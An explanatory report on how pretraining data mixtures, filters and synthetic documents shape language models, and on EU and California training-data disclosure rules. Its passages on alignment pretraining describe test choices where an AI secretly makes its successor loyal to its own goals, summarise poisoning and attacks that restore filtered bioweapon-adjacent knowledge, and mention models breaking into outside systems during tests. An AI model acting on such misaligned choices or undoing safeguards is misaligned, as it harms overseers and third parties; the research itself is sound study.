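Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, tried to measure that relationship directly. They found that a simple formula fits it well:

error on text of type *i* = *c* + *k* × exp(*t*₁*r*₁ + *t*₂*r*₂ + …)

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the weights of the sources. The number *c* is the error that would remain under any mixture, and *k* sets the scale of the part that the mixture can change. Each *t* describes how one source affects the error on this type of text, and is negative if the source reduces the error and positive if it increases it. The values of *c*, *k* and each *t* come from fitting the formula to the results of trial runs.

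Suppose that for errors on code, *c* is 1, *k* is 2, the *t* for code is −3 and every other *t* is zero. The formula then gives:

| Weight of code (illustrative) | Predicted error on code |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.48 |
| 20% | 2.10 |
| 30% | 1.81 |
| 40% | 1.60 |

Each additional ten percentage points of code in the training data helps less than the last and leaves a smaller share for other data. Given a formula for how the mixture affects the error on each type of text, software can search for the proportions that give the lowest total error.

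In a test with code, books and web pages, Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures and used it to predict the results of eight others. For code, the predictions were off by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.88 for a simple guess. They then trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, and used the results to choose a mixture for a model of 1 billion parameters. That model needed 73% of the training steps to match one trained on the dataset's default mixture. By the end, it was as good as the default model would have been with an estimated 48% more training.

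The fitted values of *t* suggest that most types of text had little effect on one another. As common sense would predict, a model's error on one type depended mainly on how much of that type it had trained on. But dialogue helped with general internet text, while code and mathematics made the model slightly worse at prose. The weak effects between most types are hard to reconcile with DoReMi's improvement on sources that it had nearly eliminated, though a large web crawl contains some of almost every type of text and may have made up for what was removed.

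Researchers still disagree about the right formula. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes one that led to better mixtures than four earlier methods, including Ye's, in all four settings tested. Its plain-language summary describes the existing formulas as black boxes because they fit past results without explaining them.

The method behind Olmo 3 uses a version of Ye's formula. With it, Chen and colleagues at Ai2 found weights that reduced the average error of models with 1 billion parameters by 12.2%, compared with using each source in proportion to its size. This is a large gain, but few developers would leave the proportions unadjusted. The gain over weights that an experienced team had set by hand would presumably be smaller.

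Data-mixture weights can mislead anyone who treats them as a record of a developer's priorities. Chen and colleagues limited how much text could be repeated. As they relaxed that limit, the best weight for pages about software development rose and the best weight for literature fell. Literature had received much of its weight because there was too little of the text that helped most on the tests. A reader who saw only the final table might have thought that Ai2 considered literature especially important.

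### Whose writing gets through the filters

Filters can change who is represented in the data in ways that aren't visible in the model's weights. Dodge, Sap and colleagues showed this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) by auditing C4, a widely used dataset that Google researchers made by filtering one month of Common Crawl. They found a surprising amount of text from patents and US military websites, along with machine translations and test questions used to score language models.

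One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained a word from a banned list. It disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages that discussed LGBTQ+ identities. The filter had no rule against either, but it ignored context, so it deleted a support group's page that used a banned word to describe its members as well as pages that used the word as an insult.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI had not released the filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description. It learns to tell books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from random pages in Common Crawl, and gives high scores to text that resembles the first group. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which they could match to census data.

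Articles from larger schools, and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores also did not match other ideas of quality, such as literary prizes or ratings of news sources for factual accuracy.

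School newspapers are an unusual kind of writing, and the sample included only schools that used a particular website template. But the sample does not affect the study's main point that a filter that learns good writing from a few collections will favour text that resembles them. In a public copy of the web-page collection OpenAI built from links popular on Reddit, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets were the most common.

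A table of weights would show little of the effect of filtering. Suppose that 1% of web pages are in a certain dialect, and that a filter removes 40% of those pages but only 10% of all others. The dialect's share falls to 0.67%, a loss of a third. The table would still have a single row for web pages, with the same weight as before.

Both studies measured how filters change the data, but neither trained one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text to compare how they treated speakers of a dialect. The effect on a model's behaviour could be smaller than the change in the data, because a model may need only a modest amount of text in a dialect to understand it, or larger if the filter removes nearly everything written in that dialect.

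In newer experiments, researchers have trained the models but not studied this question. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of the data, some with different quality filters and one without Reddit. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The scores can show that one filter produces a more accurate model, but a model could do well on all ten tests and still misunderstand many of the people who use it.

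The evidence from the data is even weaker for political opinions. The GPT-3 filter tends to select election coverage, but this could benefit articles on either side. Gururangan and colleagues note that in 2016, 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative, which probably affected the links they shared. It would take a further experiment to show whether a model trained on those links leaned the same way, and by how much.

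### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has a much clearer effect when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data would make a downloadable model safer. They trained several models with the same design but different data, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens.

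The strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words related to biological threats. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main run. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The whole filtering process used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team tested the models on questions about topics such as virology and genetic engineering, which are harmless but overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. When the models could not compare a list of possible answers, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models did as well on general knowledge and common sense as the model trained on unfiltered data.

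The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, but the models still failed to learn much of it. Other researchers had needed only a few hundred steps to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining.

When a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models used the abstract as well as the unfiltered one did. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore look up the missing information, although the user could also have searched for it. None of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

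An attempt to go further also failed. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite biology papers with false information and added these to the training data to mislead the model about the subject, but this often raised its scores. They suspect that the false papers drew the model's attention to biology and helped it guess. Even experts who know exactly what they added to a mixture can be wrong about its effect.

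### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

The web is full of fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained on this text learns to predict that an AI will behave this way, and then does so itself.

They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, trained on ordinary data. The second was trained on data from which they had filtered most discussion of AI. They added synthetic documents to the data for the other two, making up about 1% of the training tokens. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the other's described systems that considered behaving badly and chose not to.

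The test had 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable choice and a misaligned one, meaning one that goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and wrote the synthetic documents to match these questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no documents for them.

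| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% on the article questions is partly due to teaching to the test, since there were thousands of documents for each question. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is more convincing, though these covered similar themes in the same two-choice format. Choosing the right answer is also much easier than resisting a temptation during a long task, and models of this size can't do long tasks well enough for this to be tested. The team could afford only one training run for each kind of data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

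The last two rows of the table matter most for the debate about disclosure. Both models were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI, so the same list of sources and weights could describe either one. Yet one model chose the misaligned answer more than five times as often as the other. A reader would have needed to see some of the synthetic documents, or at least an honest description of what they were about, to predict this difference.

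### What post-training changes and what it hides

Few people use a model that has only been pretrained, so if post-training erased the effects of the pretraining mixture, most users would have little reason to care what was in the mixture.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article questions, the model with ordinary data chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with stories of well-behaved AI. The difference was smaller than before post-training, but most of it remained.

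The model trained on stories of badly behaved AI behaved the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned more clearly what it is. If so, someone who saw a large amount of such text in the mixture and predicted a more dangerous assistant would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

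This post-training was simpler than that of leading companies. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people rather than deception by the AI. A longer and better-targeted programme might have made the models behave more alike. Alignment pretraining also failed to prevent a known problem in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave more generally.

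There is some evidence that pretraining has a more lasting effect than it appears to. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models given further training tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they compared filtering with other safeguards, including circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking worked well at first, but when the team trained the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no intention of attacking it, the protection quickly wore off and the biological knowledge came back. The filtered models still lacked that knowledge because they had never learned it.

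Post-training had hidden that knowledge without removing it. Pretraining data is therefore most informative about models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can undo the post-training. When people can use a model only through a company's service, post-training and the company's other safeguards have more influence on what users see.

Data added at the end of training can also change a model's behaviour. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI only in an extra billion tokens after the main run. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received about ten times as many such stories throughout training. A developer could therefore make most of this change in the last fraction of a per cent of training, using data that a published mixture for the main run would not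 include.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these results come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Methods for choosing weights assume that if one mixture beats another in a small model, it will also do so in a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* calls this "rank invariance".

The assumption holds fairly well when the models differ moderately in size. Magnusson and colleagues compared their 25 datasets in pairs, and found that results from models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted which dataset was better for a model of 1 billion in about 80% of the 300 pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from models of several sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computing. Results on some tests, including one of social common sense, were hard to predict with small models of any size.

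The trial models can also be too small. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of data mixtures in small models matched the ranking in models of 1 billion parameters, on a scale where 1 means identical. Models of 30 million parameters scored 0.90, and models of 1 million scored 0.73. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) lists RegMix's trial models at 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found from the public code that they were closer to 15 million.

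Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in training settings can reverse which dataset looks better. They trained a model of 125 million parameters on a well-known web dataset, and another on a version from which they had removed more of the repeated text. The original dataset was better at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, but worse at a slightly higher rate. A practitioner might reasonably pick either rate, so a company that tried only one could have chosen the wrong dataset based on its test results.

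They also found a remedy, which is to train the small models with an extremely low learning rate. The small models then ranked 23 datasets in almost the same order as carefully tuned models of 1 billion parameters, with a correlation above 0.95. Training this way makes the small models less capable, but it makes the comparison between datasets fairer.

There is less evidence for larger models, but it is encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. For web pages, books, code and scientific papers, the predictions were off by 0.3% to 2.5% on average. One of their two formulas implies that the best mixture is the same at every size, and the other implies that it changes as models grow. The second fitted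 the small models better, but neither was consistently better at predicting the large ones. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports better test scores from its mixtures in models of up to 55 billion parameters, though these models use only 1.2 billion parameters at a time.

All of this concerns capability, and nobody can yet use small models to predict the conduct of large ones in a comparable way. Tice and colleagues say they do not know how the effect of their stories changes with scale, or whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for a bigger model. The leading models also go through much more post-training and can use search tools, both of which could weaken the effects of pretraining data.

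### What a reader could predict from the mixture

How much a citizen, journalist or buyer could learn by reading a data mixture depends on what they want to know.

| Question about the model | What weights and sources would support | What else the reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Will it be better at code, or at Polish, than the last version? | A reasonable guess at the direction if the share has changed a lot | Trial results, to know how much |
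| Does it lack knowledge of a subject? | A good guess if the developer says it filtered the subject out | Test results, and whether the model can search |
| Does it understand a particular dialect? | Very little | The share of that dialect that each filter removed, and tests with speakers |
| Which political opinions will it favour? | Very little | Tests of the finished model |
| Will it deceive its users? | Almost nothing | The content of text about AI, details of post-training, and tests |
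| Has someone planted a hidden flaw in it? | Nothing | Access to the documents |

The last row follows from the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, because their 250 documents would be too small a share to appear in any published table.

Even the first row needs some care. DoReMi cut the weight of biomedical papers by more than 95%, yet the model still became better at predicting them. Comparing two versions from the same developer, with similar filters and post-training, is more reliable than comparing two companies. Readers can also predict the effect of an absence more reliably than that of a small change. A model trained on no Welsh will not be able to use it, but nobody could tell from the mixture weights alone whether 0.2% or 0.3% is enough.

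Developers that choose weights by experiment already have much of the missing information in their fitted formulas. If a company published its formula along with its mixture, a member of a citizens' assembly could enter a higher weight for one source and see an estimate of how much worse the model would do at everything else. But a formula can only predict scores on the tests the developer ran. Ai2's 52 tests covered mathematics, code and common-sense questions, so an assembly that cared about Welsh would have to get a Welsh test added before the trials began.

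## What the European Union's training-data summaries reveal

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, a company that brings a general-purpose AI model to the EU market must publish a summary of the data used to train it. By December 2026, researchers had found 80 of these summaries. Nobody in the EU has a general right to see a developer's mixture weights or the results of its trials.

Recital 107 in the preamble, which explains this duty, sets two competing aims. The summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, for example by listing the main data collections. It should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025, after considering 111 stakeholders' comments on a draft. The stakeholders included developers, rights holders'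 groups and universities.

### What the form requires

Developers must describe the data used in every stage of training, including post-training. They do not have to describe text that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it.

| Part of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| General information | The amount of text, images, audio and video, each in one of three size bands; types of content; languages; date of the newest data |
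| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
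| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any, and which AI models produced it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books the developer scanned |
| Processing | How the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The size bands are very wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. GPT-3 and Olmo 3 would both fall in the middle band, although Olmo 3 trained on about twenty times as much text. The top band starts at 1 billion for images and at 1 million hours, or about 114 years, for audio and video.

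A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. Developers measure this after filtering, and the template does not tell them to count repeated passes. Suppose a company trained on the six sources of Olmo 3, each as a separate public dataset. Together they hold 9.3 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 279 billion. The code dataset has only 137 billion, so the company would not have to name it, even though three passes over it supplied nearly 7% of the tokens used in training.

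The list of domains may be the most revealing part of the form. FineWeb, the public web dataset, draws on about 4 million domains, and a company that had crawled the same pages itself would have to list 400,000 of them. Small and medium-sized firms may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For FineWeb, that would be the 1,000 domains that supply 13% of its pages.

Open Future and Mozilla had asked for only the top 5% of domains, so the template is stricter than their blueprint on this point. But they also wanted each domain's weight, which the template does not require. The template requires the list only for pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl on its behalf. A company that takes the same pages from Common Crawl can name Common Crawl without listing any domains.

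The rule is also hard to interpret. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty about whether the 10% applies to each type of content or to all content combined, and about how to measure the content. Bertuzzi warned that the rule's vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

### Why the mixture is missing

Under paragraph 22 of the Commission's notice, developers can keep their mixture weights secret. They give only the total for each type of content across all sources.

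For example, two hypothetical developers could each train a model on 12 trillion tokens of web pages and code. One might use 90% web pages and 10% code, and the other equal amounts of each. The second model would probably be much better at programming, but both companies would tick the same size band and could give the same description of their sources.

The Commission's reason was confidentiality. It wanted developers to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" to themselves, and to give details only where people needed them to exercise a right under EU law. This suits someone with a legal claim better than someone curious about what a model learned from. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future recognises its own ideas in the template's categories and coverage of all training stages, but complains that the Commission replaced exact figures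 for size and composition with broad ranges.

Even exact figures would have left some information out. The template requires developers to name the models that generated synthetic data, but not to describe the data's topics. Tice and colleagues tested stories of well-behaved AI and stories of badly behaved AI. If one AI model had written both sets, a developer using the first and a developer using the second could have filled in that part of the form identically.

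### Deadlines and fines

The duty to publish a training-data summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models. A developer must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly changes what the summary should say. A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added and names the original model.

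Developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but the European Commission expects them to state and justify each gap.

The AI Office could start enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is a serious sum even for a large developer, unlike the likely penalty under California's law. But the office checks only whether the developer filled in the form properly.

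### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, follows the template closely and is seven pages long.

OpenAI ticked the top band for text (more than 10 trillion tokens), images (more than a billion), and audio and video (more than a million hours each). For text, the top band is no longer very informative. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared the summaries available in July 2026 and found Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and GPT-5.5 in that band, along with SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

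OpenAI names only Common Crawl under large public datasets and does not specify which of the archive's snapshots it used. Ai2 used 104 of them for Olmo 3. Without a list of the snapshots, a site owner cannot look up which of her pages OpenAI might have had. Even with a list, she could not be sure that a page had passed the filters.

OpenAI also used its own crawler, GPTBot, so it had to list domains. Instead, it gave types of site, including academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals". A newspaper can't even tell from this whether OpenAI considers news an important source.

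Under the form's instructions, developers are supposed to list the top 10% of domain names, with "example.com" given as an example, so it is difficult to read the instructions as allowing them to name none. OpenAI could still defend this answer by citing the Commission's notice, which describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form" and might seem to allow a description.

According to OpenAI, the crawled data runs from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company did not exist until December 2015. Either someone else collected the earliest pages, or the dates refer to when people wrote them. OpenAI doesn't explain which.

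OpenAI ticked "Other", rather than "Yes" or "No", when asked whether it had concluded commercial licences with rights holders. It explains that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public material, such as archives. Readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI licensed anything for training, even though this question is among the least demanding on the form.

Someone who read only the first answer on user data would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used people's chats. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained on people's interactions with the model, and "Yes" when asked about its other products. It gave ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, as examples, and added that it may train on interactions with them, subject to users' privacy settings. OpenAI may have taken "the model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which the public could not use before its release.

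Other answers are more informative. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, and says it hired experienced professionals to write examples of office work. It also says it uses a US government list of markets notorious for piracy to help decide which sites to exclude. It is vaguer about illegal content, saying that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and comparison with fingerprints of known illegal files. That wording doesn't confirm that it has used any of them.

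OpenAI applies the same descriptions to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". It can describe future training data only because the descriptions are so broad.

### How Apertus differs

Apertus is a family of open language models from a Swiss public consortium. The summary published by the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) on 17 July 2026 names the four models it covers: the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus 1.5, each with and without post-training as an assistant. Anyone who downloads one of these models can therefore tell that the summary applies to it.

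Apertus also relies mainly on Common Crawl, but its developers use only public data with identifiable versions, as Schlag (2026) explains in a presentation on the project. They have also released the programs that prepare the data. Schlag reports that respecting opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. OpenAI describes how its crawler obeys opt-outs but does not disclose how much text this excluded, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference the policy made.

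Apertus is an easier case. Its developers had fewer questions to answer for the first version because, as Maynard notes, they reported no user data, no commercial licences and no crawling of their own. A public project that releases its methods also has few secrets to protect. Yet even these developers, who have one of the best records, left the crawling section incomplete for version 1.5. They declared crawlers but gave no details of how they had used them, according to *Apertus v1.5*, an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin.

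### Grading the summaries

Two researchers from that group and one from Mozilla designed the first systematic way to grade these documents. Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address or named its crawler. An evaluator scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted the score by the question's importance. A second person checked the scores.

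The questions cover transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can easily get the document and understand it).

By January 2026, the team could find only four summaries, none from a leading commercial developer. They added a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but not labelled as an AI Act summary.

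| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish project | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft left out whole sections and answered one question about data with the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document deserved its low score, but the score does not show that Microsoft broke the law. Phi-4 was on the market before August 2025, so its formal summary was not due until 2027.

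A high grade does not always mean that the public learned a lot. The template requires very little information about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trained its image model only on such data, earned an A for usefulness with a short document. The grades also cannot show that an answer is true, because the researchers had no access to the training data. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), points for "correctness" depended partly on date formats and missing links.

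That evaluation also shows why a rights holder should look at the grades for each section. GPT-5.5's summary scored 48% for usefulness overall, but only 8% for public datasets and 24% for crawled pages, the two sections that matter most to a website owner. It scored 100% for usefulness on private datasets, even though OpenAI disclosed very little about them, apparently because a vague answer can still be easy to understand.

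The group has kept counting since then. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, its online tracker, listed 80 summaries at the start of December 2026, of which it had graded 64. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
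| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Small and public developers have mostly done better on the summaries than large companies, which suggests that developers can manage the form without a big legal department. This is weaker evidence about willingness to disclose, because several of the best performers had already chosen to be open.

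The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the group found none. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries found and 20 missing on 7 August. The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of models without one stayed at a little over a third because the group also identified more models that needed one.

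Some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find, since no official register lists them and the researchers found OpenAI's on a general help page. Others may not be legally required. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Not publishing one would be lawful if Sol were only a modified version of Luna. The number missing could also be higher than 46, because neither of the tracker's lists includes Alibaba.

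A company can publish a lot about its training data without producing the summary that the Act requires. IBM scored 95 points in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, far above the average, yet four of its Granite models are on the list of models with missing summaries.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the leading companies largely ignored the duty. In December 2025, the think tank Open Future complained in a comment, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that major developers were releasing new models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. At the time, Google's account of the data behind Gemini 3 Pro was a short passage in the model's general documentation. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any summaries using the template, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data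 Transparency* (2026). All three had done so by the time the tracker listed 80 summaries.

The prospect of fines probably explains much of the change, though companies also released many new models that needed summaries. Twelve of the 16 documents not yet graded in December came from Microsoft, and several of those covered older Phi models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

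News reports differ slightly on what the questions covered. In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a Commission spokesman described them as mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv, which interviewed the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported that the office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules and separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. This fits Mätzler's account, in which developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

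Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. That suggests the Commission began with companies that had disclosed nothing, and that companies with vague summaries had less to fear at first.

The grades for OpenAI are consistent with this. GPT-5.5, which the Dublin group evaluated in July, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra, whose summary appeared nine days after the requests went out, received the same grades. Nine days is too short to expect a company to rethink its approach, but OpenAI had known since July 2025 what the form required.

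The European Commission must request information from a company before it opens a formal investigation. If the company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not answering. It can also evaluate a model or order a company to correct its summary. The Commission calls discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", so it may settle many cases without a public decision. These discussions could improve the summaries quickly, but outsiders would not learn what the Commission had considered inadequate.

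The office must also attend to safety. The first requests followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. Because the office has so few staff for all its duties, it may reasonably put off pursuing a missing list of domains.

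### Why developers write so little

Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its summaries comply with the Act. In January, OpenAI and Google had both told Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. That was a better excuse for the domain list, whose 10% rule is unclear, than for publishing no summary at all.

Companies usually justify withholding details by saying that rivals could use them to infer their training strategy. PYMNTS reports this concern in connection with California's law, but it applies equally in Europe. It is a reasonable objection to publishing mixture weights, and the Commission has already accepted it. It is a less convincing reason to omit what the Commission still requires, because the Commission took trade secrets into account when it decided to require domain names.

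Naming domains also creates legal risks that companies are less likely to mention. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries name no domains, and a list that included Reddit's would have given Reddit useful evidence. The Dublin group's August review found that no developer had named the sites it crawled, and that no summary mentioned any source then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. This silence does not show that the companies used those sources, because they would have had the same reason to stay silent either way.

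The AI Office could reduce this advantage without changing the law. It could decide publicly whether a description of site types satisfies the template, and require developers to identify the Common Crawl snapshots they used. If OpenAI then had to publish its list, competitors would find it harder to justify withholding theirs.

Adding the mixture would require a new template, and the Commission has said it may review the current one as it gains experience. Instead of exact weights, developers could report a band for each kind of source, such as under 5%, 5% to 25%, or more than 25% of training tokens. Readers could then tell the two invented developers apart, since one used 10% code and the other 50%, but a rival would still have to run most of its own trials.

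## Whether disclosure gives away trade secrets: California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The state has no form like the European Commission's template, so developers decide how much detail to include. Three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing it. xAI says the law would force it to hand trade secrets to its competitors. To win, it has to persuade judges that the secrets exist and that a summary would reveal them.

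### What AB 2013 requires

The law requires anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California to describe its training data on their own website. This includes individuals and government agencies as well as companies (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to systems and substantial modifications released since 1 January 2022, even if people use them for free (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does or how well it works. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download, so a student who fine-tunes an image generator and puts it online could owe the same kind of summary as Google.

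The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and national security, military or defence systems available only to federal bodies.

The summary must cover twelve topics. A federal judge listed them in an order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprints in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The table lists them alongside the objections in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company's request to block the law while the case continues.

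| Topic | Does xAI call the answer a trade secret? |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Yes |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | Yes |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges or estimates | Yes |
| 4. Types of data points | Yes |
| 5. Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent | Only if the state wants more than "yes" or "no" |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes |
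| 7. Whether they include personal information | Only if the state wants more than "yes" or "no" |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Only if the state wants more than "yes" or "no" |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why | Only if the state wants more than "yes" or "no" |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | No specific objection |
| 11. When it first used the data | No specific objection |
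| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Only if the state wants more than "yes" or "no" |

Mixture weights are not on the list. A developer that gave the size of each dataset would hint at them, but sizes given as ranges would reveal very little. Suppose a company reports 1 to 10 trillion tokens of web text and 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens of code. Code could make up anything from 1% to 50% of the collection, and readers would still not know how often the company repeated it in training.

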